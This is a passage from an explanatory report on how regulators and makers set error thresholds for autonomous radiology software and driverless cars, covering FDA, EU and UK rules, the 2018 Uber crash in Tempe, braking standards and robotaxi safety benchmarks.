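The FDA does not appear to have authorised any radiology software to clear images without a doctor reading them. Its recent decisions keep a doctor involved. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* reports that the FDA authorised a program that looks for signs of Parkinson's disease and similar disorders in brain scans, on the condition that doctors use it only alongside other tests. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had granted "breakthrough" status to its software for drafting chest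 X-ray reports. That status speeds up a review but does not permit sale, and a clinician would still approve each report.

The caution is easier to understand when one considers what would happen without the software. In primary care, IDx-DR is mostly used on patients who would not otherwise have been examined. In a radiology department, autonomous software would replace a radiologist who would have read the film, so it has to be compared with that radiologist.

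### Can the maker move the threshold later?

In a discussion paper on AI, the FDA says that changes that significantly affect a device's performance need a new application. On that principle, a maker would need a new application to raise the fictional breast-screening cut-off from 10 to 25, which would triple the missed cancers.

A predetermined change control plan lets a device's maker get permission for changes in advance. The FDA defines the plan as a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the original application, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all medical devices that contain AI.

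That definition doesn't exclude a change of cut-off, so a maker could presumably include one if it specified the range and the test. A plan for the fictional software might allow any cut-off between 8 and 12, provided that testing on a fresh set of cases showed an upper bound on the false omission rate below 1 in 1,000. The FDA would probably resist a plan that let the maker miss more cancers to save more readings, because the agency would be approving a trade-off before anyone had measured it.

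Hospitals also need to know when a device has changed. For one type of radiology software, which takes measurements from images, the federal rule in the eCFR requires the label to disclose that the device has a plan for changes, describe the changes made under it and summarise current performance. A hospital could then recalculate its expected misses from the new figures.

### Europe leaves the number to the maker

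A medical device sold in the European Union needs a CE mark, which declares that the device complies with EU law. The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Diagnostic software usually belongs in class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

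For these three classes, a notified body must check the maker's evidence. A notified body is an independent organisation appointed by a member state to assess products, and the maker chooses and pays it. The evidence includes a clinical evaluation, in which the maker gathers studies of the device and justifies why they are enough to support the claims made for it. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity.

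Makers usually manage risk by following ISO 14971, an international standard for medical devices. They identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, compare each risk with criteria they have set themselves, and reduce it. They then judge whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable given the benefits.

Suppose a maker estimates that its chest X-ray software will miss a serious finding in 1 of every 1,000 films it clears, and that one in ten of those patients will be seriously harmed before another test reveals the problem. The risk is then one serious harm per 10,000 cleared films. This would be acceptable under a policy that allows one per 5,000, but if the policy allowed only one per 50,000, the maker would have to tighten the cut-off or restrict who may use the software. The standard requires each maker to have such a policy but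 doesn't specify the figure. EU law also requires makers to reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so meeting their own limit may not be enough.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, went through this system in 2022. Nash and colleagues describe its class IIb mark as the first for autonomously reporting chest X-rays with "no abnormality". A missed lung cancer can kill, so a stricter reading of the rules might have put the software in class III. The regulation requires makers to publish a summary of their safety and clinical evidence for class III devices, but not for most IIb devices, so a hospital considering a IIb product may have to ask the company what error rate it regarded as acceptable.

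### A European mark for unread mammograms

In September 2026 Vara, the Berlin company whose software the PRAIM study used, announced a class IIb CE mark for software that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads every examination that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. The mark covers only organised screening (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*), so a clinic may not use this mode for a woman who has found a lump.

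Constantin also points out that the company's main study, PRAIM, tested a different mode, in which radiologists still read the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. The study can therefore help to estimate how many cancers the new mode would miss, but it did not show what happens when no radiologist reads those mammograms.

Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system built around the software. The system sets the cut-off for each site, tracks changes in equipment and in rates of cancer detection and recall, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the figures move outside defined limits. Such monitoring is a sensible condition for letting software work unsupervised, since a cut-off that is safe at one site may be unsafe at another. But Vara's announcements don't state the limits or the miss rate the cut-off is meant to achieve, and a screening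 programme would need both to judge whether they are acceptable.

The mark makes the software legal to sell, but each country decides whether its screening programme uses it. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt the new mode immediately.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, which covers both ChestLink and Vara. The act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, again without giving a number. Makers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this, so buyers should at least find a figure there.

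The act also requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For medical images, this does not require a person to check every case. Vara interprets it as keeping a person "on the loop" to watch the system's overall performance, and built its monitoring for that purpose. This interpretation seems reasonable, but a person who sees only daily statistics can't override a wrong report on a particular woman, so a stricter authority might require more.

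As adopted, the act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to August 2028. In its September 2026 announcement, Vara still said the act "will require" human oversight.

### Britain requires a person to sign

In Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require every X-ray examination to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator, and a recorded clinical evaluation. Nash and colleagues conclude that a human operator must be the final signatory, so a hospital may not let software issue the report, however accurate it is. On that interpretation, the ban would also cover mammograms and CT scans, but not retinal photographs or MRI, which use no ionising radiation.

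The rule has a medical rationale as well as a legal one. A clinical evaluation includes what the result means for the patient, which depends on why the X-ray was taken. Software given only the image can't account for that reason. But a human signature doesn't guarantee that judgement either, if a radiologist with a long queue signs hundreds of reports that the software has already marked as normal.

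Removing the signature would leave legal questions open. Nash and colleagues argue that data protection law entitles patients to refuse a diagnosis made only by a machine, so hospitals would need another way to read the images of patients who opt out. It is also unclear who would be liable for a missed cancer. In their instructions, manufacturers typically assign responsibility to the health professional who uses the software, but autonomous reporting involves no such professional.

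Nash and colleagues want doctors, patients, companies and regulators to agree on the safety thresholds that would justify amending the regulations. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is revising its rules for medical AI, but approving a product would not remove the need for a signature. The EDITH breast-screening trial complies with current law because a specialist sees every scan.

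### Who chooses the number?

In both the United States and the European Union, the company proposes the error rate. The American regulator discusses it before the trial and publishes its reasoning afterwards, while in Europe a notified body examines the company's criteria, usually in private. British law has not addressed what error rate to allow for X-rays. Nash and colleagues suggest that software should at least meet the reporting standards of the Royal College of Radiologists, which would give the medical profession much more influence over the error rate.

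Clinics and hospitals have limited say over the cut-off. A clinic that buys IDx-DR gets a fixed one, and Vara's system sets it at each screening site. This prevents a short-staffed department from loosening the cut-off to clear a backlog, but also prevents a hospital with sicker patients from choosing a stricter one, as tuberculosis programmes do when they calibrate software locally. Hospitals mainly choose whether to use the product and for which patients.

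Patients have had the least influence. The FDA recorded that the application for IDx-DR included no specific information on their views. EDITH's researchers, by contrast, agreed their limit on extra recalls with representatives of patients and the public. Such consultation might lead to strict requirements for autonomous software. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work alone.

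## How does a driving system trade false alarms against missed hazards?

A breast-screening program uses a single cut-off on each mammogram's score to decide what happens next, while a driverless car applies several cut-offs in the second or two before it brakes. A mistake at any of them can make the car brake unnecessarily or fail to brake for a person.

### From a sensor reading to the brakes

In 2018 the ride-hailing company Uber was testing its own automated driving system in Tempe, Arizona, when one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the software in unusual detail. It worked in four steps:

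1. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detected an object and tracked its position and speed.
2. The software classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
3. It predicted the object's path from its class and its past movements.
4. If that path crossed the car's own, the software slowed the car, steered around the object or braked.

Engineers set a threshold at each step from detection to braking. They decide how strong a sensor signal must be to count as an object, how high the confidence score for the object's class must be, how close the object's predicted path must come to the car's, and how urgent the danger must be before the car brakes hard. A low detection threshold doesn't help if the software then wrongly predicts that the object will stay out of the car's way.

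The software can also set a threshold by how long it waits before reacting to a possible hazard. Each new sensor reading gives it more evidence, but at 60 km/h the car travels another 1.7 metres every tenth of a second.

### Why a car can't brake for everything

Suppose a driverless car travelling at 60 km/h brakes hard for a shadow, at 6 m/s². A driver following one second behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes just as hard. The second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 32 km/h.

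Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of those another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These 25 help explain why the company worried about needless braking, though some probably had other causes, since drivers also hit cars that have stopped for good reason.

A hypothetical fleet illustrates the trade-off. Per million miles, it encounters 10 real emergencies and 10,000 harmless things, such as blowing bags, that briefly look like emergencies. One in every 500 needless hard stops causes a rear-end crash.

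| Policy | Needless hard stops | Rear-end crashes they cause | Emergencies that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake hard | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Brake at the first sign | 10,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Wait 0.3 seconds for more evidence | 100 | 0.2 | 1 |

If all crashes count equally, braking hard at the first sign of a hazard is worse than never braking hard. Waiting is best unless a crash in a real emergency is more than about 20 times as bad as a rear-end crash. Hitting a pedestrian may well be that bad. If so, the fleet should wait less than 0.3 seconds or find a milder first response than a hard stop. Braking at the first sign would also mean an emergency stop every 100 miles, which few passengers would accept.

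False braking already happens on ordinary roads. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, describes an investigation of Freightliner trucks by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The investigation covers 18 complaints of automatic braking with nothing in the road, and some of the trucks stopped completely in the travel lane. Truckers have also blamed overpass shadows and guardrails on curves for setting off the brakes.

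### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when she was about 110 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
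|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

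Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them, it usually predicted the object would stay where it was. If it classified an object as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it assumed the object would follow its lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The sensors tracked her the whole time, so a more sensitive detection threshold would have made no difference.

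At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. The car then took no action for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and told investigators it was meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the car gave no alarm when the delay began.

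When the second was up, the software would apply its maximum braking only if that could still prevent the crash. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that full braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, with a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond, would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. If Uber had removed only the one-second pause, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach even 7 m/s².

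The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse, but it would probably still have been better than no emergency braking.

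### The errors that Uber's design tolerated

Uber could accept so many missed hazards from the software only because it counted on the operator to catch them. Under the cost rule, a reliable backup lowers the expected harm from a miss and so raises the threshold for braking. If an operator catches 95% of the hazards the software misses, one in 20 leads to a crash. If the operator catches only 60%, eight in 20 do, so a threshold chosen for the first operator is far too high for the second.

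The operator in Tempe was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. On a later night, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in the road from 194 metres away, although the driver presumably knew where to look.

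But investigators also described the operator's inattention as a typical effect of automation, and criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the emergency, when the design relied on her most, the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's concern about false alarms explains the one-second pause better than it explains the lack of hard braking afterward. When the pause ended, the software still predicted a collision, but it did not brake hard because hard braking could no longer prevent one. In effect, the design treated a crash at 17 mph as no better than one at 39 mph. The NTSB found that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

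Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a crash less severe. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving.

### Europe's time-to-collision rule

European rules put a number on the moment from which a driverless car must be able to avoid a crash. Time to collision is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. When a vehicle cuts in, the European Commission requires a fully automated vehicle to avoid it if the time to collision exceeds

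*v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ* / 2

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second, *β* is the hardest braking expected, *ρ* is the time needed to start braking, and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force.

The first term is the time the car would take to cover its braking distance, *v*² / (2*β*), at its original speed. The second adds the delay before the brakes act. The third accounts for the time lost while braking builds up, which is about half of the build-up time if braking increases evenly.

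For passengers who are seated and belted, the regulation sets *β* at 6 m/s², *ρ* at 0.1 seconds and *τ* at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the limit is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres.

| Closing speed | Passengers seated and belted | Passengers standing or unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

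A shuttle with standing passengers gets about twice as long because hard braking could throw them to the floor. The regulation assumes that it brakes at only 2.4 m/s² when a vehicle cuts in, and so accepts some collisions that harder braking would have prevented. If the other road user is a cyclist or pedestrian, the assumed braking, *β*, goes back up to 6 m/s², even with passengers standing. The Commission did not assign values to these harms, but the figures imply that it accepts more risk to passengers to protect a cyclist or pedestrian than to avoid another vehicle.

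The rule defines which collisions count as errors, but it doesn't set a detection threshold or an error rate. A collision with a car that cuts in 1.7 seconds ahead at 60 km/h is a failure, while one at 1.5 seconds may be unavoidable. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

Below the limit, the car still has to act. A manufacturer must show that people are safer if the car stops trying to avoid a crash and tries to reduce its severity instead before allowing the car to do so. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The Tempe car slowed by only about 7 km/h in the last 1.2 seconds before impact, and that was largely because it was already slowing for a turn.

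The regulation's performance requirements are much vaguer about needless braking. They call for stable behaviour that avoids disrupting traffic but set no maximum number of false stops. To pass the cut-in test, a manufacturer could therefore make its cars brake too readily, and the authority would have to judge whether they did so too often.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment, goes further for cars that park themselves. They must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path while travelling at no more than 30 km/h. Whether a car can meet this apparent tolerance of zero depends on its speed. By the formula, it needs about 8 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 1.3 metres from 10 km/h, so the manufacturer has to make it crawl where a child could run out 2 metres ahead. In a car park, crawling and stopping unnecessarily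 do little more than lengthen the trip.

### The American braking rule

The American rule covers ordinary new cars, in which automatic emergency braking backs up a human driver. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires these systems to brake for both vehicles and pedestrians, and estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year. In the hardest tests, a car approaching another at up to 62 mph must avoid touching it.

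The rule also includes two tests for false alarms, according to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which the eCFR describes as the kind road crews lay over damaged pavement. In the other, it drives between two vehicles outside its path. In both, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking, about a quarter of the braking in a full emergency stop, so a system can brake mildly for a false alarm and still pass.

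These tests catch crude mistakes but can't establish how often a car brakes for nothing. By the rule of three, even 30 clean runs over the plate would show only that the car brakes for fewer than one plate in ten. Neither test involves overpass shadows or windblown bags.

Boigon (2024), in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*, reported that carmakers argue the no-contact requirement will increase false alarms. The argument has some force at high speed. Under the European assumptions about brakes, a car closing at 50 km/h can wait to brake until 1.4 seconds before impact, when the obstacle is 20 metres away. At 100 km/h (62 mph), it has to start braking 2.6 seconds before impact, at 71 metres. In that extra time, the vehicle ahead might turn off, or the driver might steer around it, and braking would then have been unnecessary.

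An industry group called the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and asked a court to overturn the rule, according to *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (Shepardson, 2025). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that by April 2026, the lawsuit and a change of government had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form.

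On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The change is not yet final, although the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if it were. The agency is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, which suggests that it could still change the balance between false alarms and missed hazards.

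In 2024, NHTSA considered the technology mature because many cars from 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided collisions in its tests. But its early tests of 2025 models found that they performed poorly at high speed and in low light. The weakness in low light is serious because 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and found it odd when the government is hurrying driverless cars onto the road. The comparison is not quite fair, because driverless cars usually carry more and better sensors, but the group has a point about thresholds. In an ordinary car, the driver may still brake for a hazard that the software ignores, so the carmaker has a reason to set a high threshold for braking. A driverless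 car needs a lower threshold because it has no driver to brake when the software doesn't.

### Driving less, slowing down and stopping

A driverless car cannot hand a decision to a person in the last second before a crash, the way an imaging system can refer a difficult scan to a radiologist. Deferral in a driverless car mostly means avoiding such decisions by limiting where and when the car drives, slowing down or stopping.

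A narrower operational design domain (ODD) reduces the service a car can provide. Uber kept its test cars off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, and limited them to 45 mph. It let them drive in any lighting and on roads that people might cross anywhere, although the software made no allowance for such crossings. A daytime-only ODD would have reduced testing hours but given the operator a much better view of the road. In Europe, the manufacturer sets the ODD, and the car must detect conditions such as rain, fog and darkness and anticipate when it is about to leave its ODD.

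Slowing down gently is less disruptive than braking hard and is often the best response to a doubtful object. Suppose a car at 60 km/h needs one more second to tell whether an object is a hazard. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during that second and then at 6 m/s², it stops in about 34 metres, compared with 40 if it holds its speed for that second before braking at 6 m/s². If the object turns out to be a bag, the car has lost only 7 km/h, and the driver behind has probably had no trouble. Slowing too often would still make journeys slow and jerky, and could tempt other drivers into risky overtaking.

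Stopping is the strongest form of deferral. European rules require the car to come to a stop, called a minimal risk condition, after a serious fault or at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). It must stop in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 60 km/h takes about four seconds and 35 metres, which gives traffic behind time to react but is too slow when a person steps into the road.

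The safest place for a car to stop may still be a traffic lane, where the stopped car can delay an ambulance or cause another crash. Moving out of the way has risks too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Its software could not defer safely because it had misunderstood what had just happened.

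### Asking a remote assistant

The remaining option is to ask a remote operator. European rules let the operator request that a stopped vehicle move itself to a better spot nearby, at no more than 6 km/h, or 100 metres a minute.

Waymo's robotaxis can request advice from remote assistants, for example on how to get past a blocked lane, while the software keeps control of the car. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, the company said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If each assistant helps one car at a time, at most about 2% of the fleet can get help at once.

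That is a limit on staffing, and we can infer little about the automation rate from it. In an hour, 70 busy assistants could give 25,200 ten-second answers or carry out 840 five-minute rescues. An outsider would need the number of requests per mile, which is not in the letter, to calculate how much the cars decide alone. Knowing how often assistants rejected the car's plan would also help. Waymo could let the cars send fewer requests if assistants nearly always approve the plan, but frequent rejections would mean the requests are preventing mistakes.

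Many cars can also need remote help at once, a problem that screening programmes rarely face. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which in effect raised the threshold for asking.

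## How safe must a driverless car be, and what must its maker show?

The thresholds in a driverless car's software determine when it brakes or stops. Somebody also has to decide how rarely the car must crash to be allowed on the road. Regulators, engineers and ethicists have proposed several standards, and a car can meet one but fail another.

Imagine a city where human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. Those who are sober, attentive and skilled have 2. A company wants to launch a robotaxi that has 3.

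### Five possible standards

The most lenient standard requires only that the car be no worse than the average driver, and the robotaxi meets it. This standard is easy to explain and can be tested with existing crash statistics. But the average includes drunk drivers and people reading their phones, so a passenger who switches to the robotaxi from a careful taxi driver would be in more danger.

A stricter standard requires the car to match a competent and careful driver, and the robotaxi fails it. British law already makes it an offence for people to drive worse than would be expected of a competent and careful driver. In a real city, nobody could look up the figure of 2, because nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover.

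A positive risk balance means that driverless cars reduce harm overall. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government made this a condition for licensing them. Overall harm depends on how far the cars drive as well as how safely. If robotaxis take over 100 million miles of human driving and injury crashes fall from 400 to 300, the balance is positive. But if cheap fares also lead people to travel another 50 million miles by robotaxi at the same crash rate, there are 450 injury crashes and the balance is negative, even though each mile is safer. The crash count also leaves out the value some of those extra trips might have to people who can't drive.

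British workplace law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis has one death every 2.7 years, and an extra sensor would halve that rate. Over five years the sensor would prevent about 0.9 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is about £1,800 per car. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the company must fit the sensor unless it costs more than about £5,500 per car.

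This standard requires a company to keep making affordable improvements even to a car that is already safer than any human driver. On its own, though, it would also allow a dangerous car that nobody could improve at a reasonable price. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines it with a limit on risk, which for members of the public is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year.

The last option is an absolute rate, such as the European Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. It doesn't depend on how well people drive, but even a low rate can mean many deaths when people drive a lot. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the European rate would mean about 10,700 deaths a year, compared with about 39,000 in 2024.

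### The argument for early release

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives under nearly all the assumptions they tried about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Over 30 years, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of American lives.

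Suppose, for example, that driverless cars could take over driving in which crashes now kill 4,000 people a year. The cars are 10% safer than human drivers today and will improve steadily until they are 90% safer in ten years. If the country allows them now, they will be 50% safer on average over the decade, and 20,000 people will die instead of the 40,000 who would die if it waited. The gap would be wider if the cars improved faster by driving more.

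The argument for early release assumes that the cars are safer from the first day. Showing that their death rate is 10% lower would take tens of billions of miles of driving, so a regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence. If that evidence was wrong and the cars were 10% more dangerous, early release would cause additional deaths until someone noticed.

It also assumes that the public will tolerate the early crashes. Suppose a scandal after two years led the government to ban the cars until year 15. Early release would have saved about 1,400 lives by then, compared with 18,000 in a country that waited ten years and avoided the scandal.

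So far, crashes have hurt individual companies more than the whole industry. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco throughout. Its injury record now shows far more than a 10% improvement, so the dilemma hardly applies to it, but a new company has no such record.

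### People ask for much more than parity

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. The risk had to be about a hundredth of the current level for half the respondents to find it broadly acceptable.

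A car that is four to five times as safe carries 75% to 80% less risk. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet that threshold, although its record on deaths is still too short to judge. Even its 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death would fall short of a hundredfold improvement.

One reason for these demands is that people overrate their own driving, as Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported in 2021 after three studies with 4,566 participants. Someone who believes they drive better than most people sees no benefit in a car that only slightly beats the average. The researchers also found a general distrust of algorithms.

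Regulators shouldn't simply adopt the survey figures, because people's inflated opinions of their own driving are a poor reason to leave others exposed to worse drivers. But pedestrians never chose to share the street with a company's product, and it seems reasonable for them to want it to be safer than human drivers before they accept a new risk that someone else profits from.

### New victims and negligent driving

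An improved average can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. Here are fictional figures for deaths per 10 billion miles.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 20 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

A fleet of robotaxis could halve the total number of road deaths but kill 50% more pedestrians and cyclists. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argue that reducing total deaths is not enough, and that a company must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo's cars show no sign of this, since their rate of crashes that injure pedestrians and cyclists is also far below the human benchmark. A regulator could set a separate limit for each group of road users.

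Koopman and Widen also object to using a good average to excuse bad driving. A person who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape blame by pointing to 20 years without a crash. They want the law to hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver, and to hold the manufacturer responsible for any breach. Uber's test car in Tempe had no way to anticipate people crossing outside a crosswalk, which would have been careless design even if the fleet's overall death rate had been very low.

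Almost any crash looks avoidable to an engineer who can replay the sensor data. A regulator that withdrew a car after every such crash could remove one that prevents far more crashes than it causes. It makes more sense to use crash rates to decide whether the fleet may operate, and the duty of care to decide who pays for a particular crash and what the company must fix.

### What European law requires

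European law starts from a standard close to parity with human driving. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under the regulation, a car also may not put the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside. If it can't avoid endangering someone, it may not favor some people over others because of their personal characteristics.

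The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, but it must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology, where this information is available. The footnote's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is only an example.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding guide from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how a company might do this. It matches each automated service with a human-driven one, so a company compares a robotaxi with taxis and a shuttle with buses.

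The legal definition's comparison with human drivers matters more than the footnote's example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If taxis in a city cause 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a robotaxi that just meets the footnote's figure is five times as dangerous as the taxis it replaces, so it would fail the definition. Human-driven trucks on fast rural roads might cause more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, in which case the definition alone would allow driverless trucks a rate above 10⁻⁷.

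The footnote's figure comes from combined data on cars, trucks, buses and coaches across the EU. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that such data include drivers who aren't competent and careful, and that drivers in fatal crashes are especially unrepresentative of those who are. They suggest that a manufacturer could choose a stricter limit to compensate. The manufacturer may also allow for the public's low tolerance of crashes by driverless cars.

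At 30 miles per hour, the European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals one death per 300 million miles, less than a third of the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that RAND used. The data are not enough to tell whether a careful driver in a European city would have an even lower rate.

### Turning scenarios into a death rate

A manufacturer can't wait for enough deaths to measure the death rate directly. One method in the guide for estimating the residual risk is to simulate many traffic situations, estimate how often the car would crash in each, and weight the results by how often each situation occurs.

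Suppose a fictional robotaxi has only three kinds of situation that could kill someone.

| Situation | Times per hour | Chance of a collision | Chance that a collision kills | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A car approaches on the wrong side at night | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
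| Total | | | | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total exactly meets the indicative European figure. The wrong-way car accounts for 40% of it, although the robotaxi encounters one only once in 100,000 hours. That frequency is also the hardest to measure. If wrong-way cars are twice as common as the company thinks, the total rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The total would also be too low if the company had forgotten a deadly situation, and the table would not show the omission.

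Ciuffo and colleagues describe combining the residual risks into one figure and comparing it with a reference value. But they warn that adding the risks up can lead to wrong conclusions, because the remaining failures mostly occur in rare conditions. They recommend supporting the numbers with other arguments. That advice is sensible, but it means the combined figure alone isn't enough for a company to prove its case or for an official to check it.

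Another method replays whole recorded trips through a new version of the software and estimates how many crashes would have occurred. A third uses road tests to measure the more common failures that together cause a rare one. Suppose the car misses a pedestrian only when its camera and lidar both fail. If the camera fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the lidar in 1 of 10,000, and the failures are independent, the car misses 1 pedestrian in 10 million. Testing each sensor separately takes tens of thousands of encounters instead of tens of millions.

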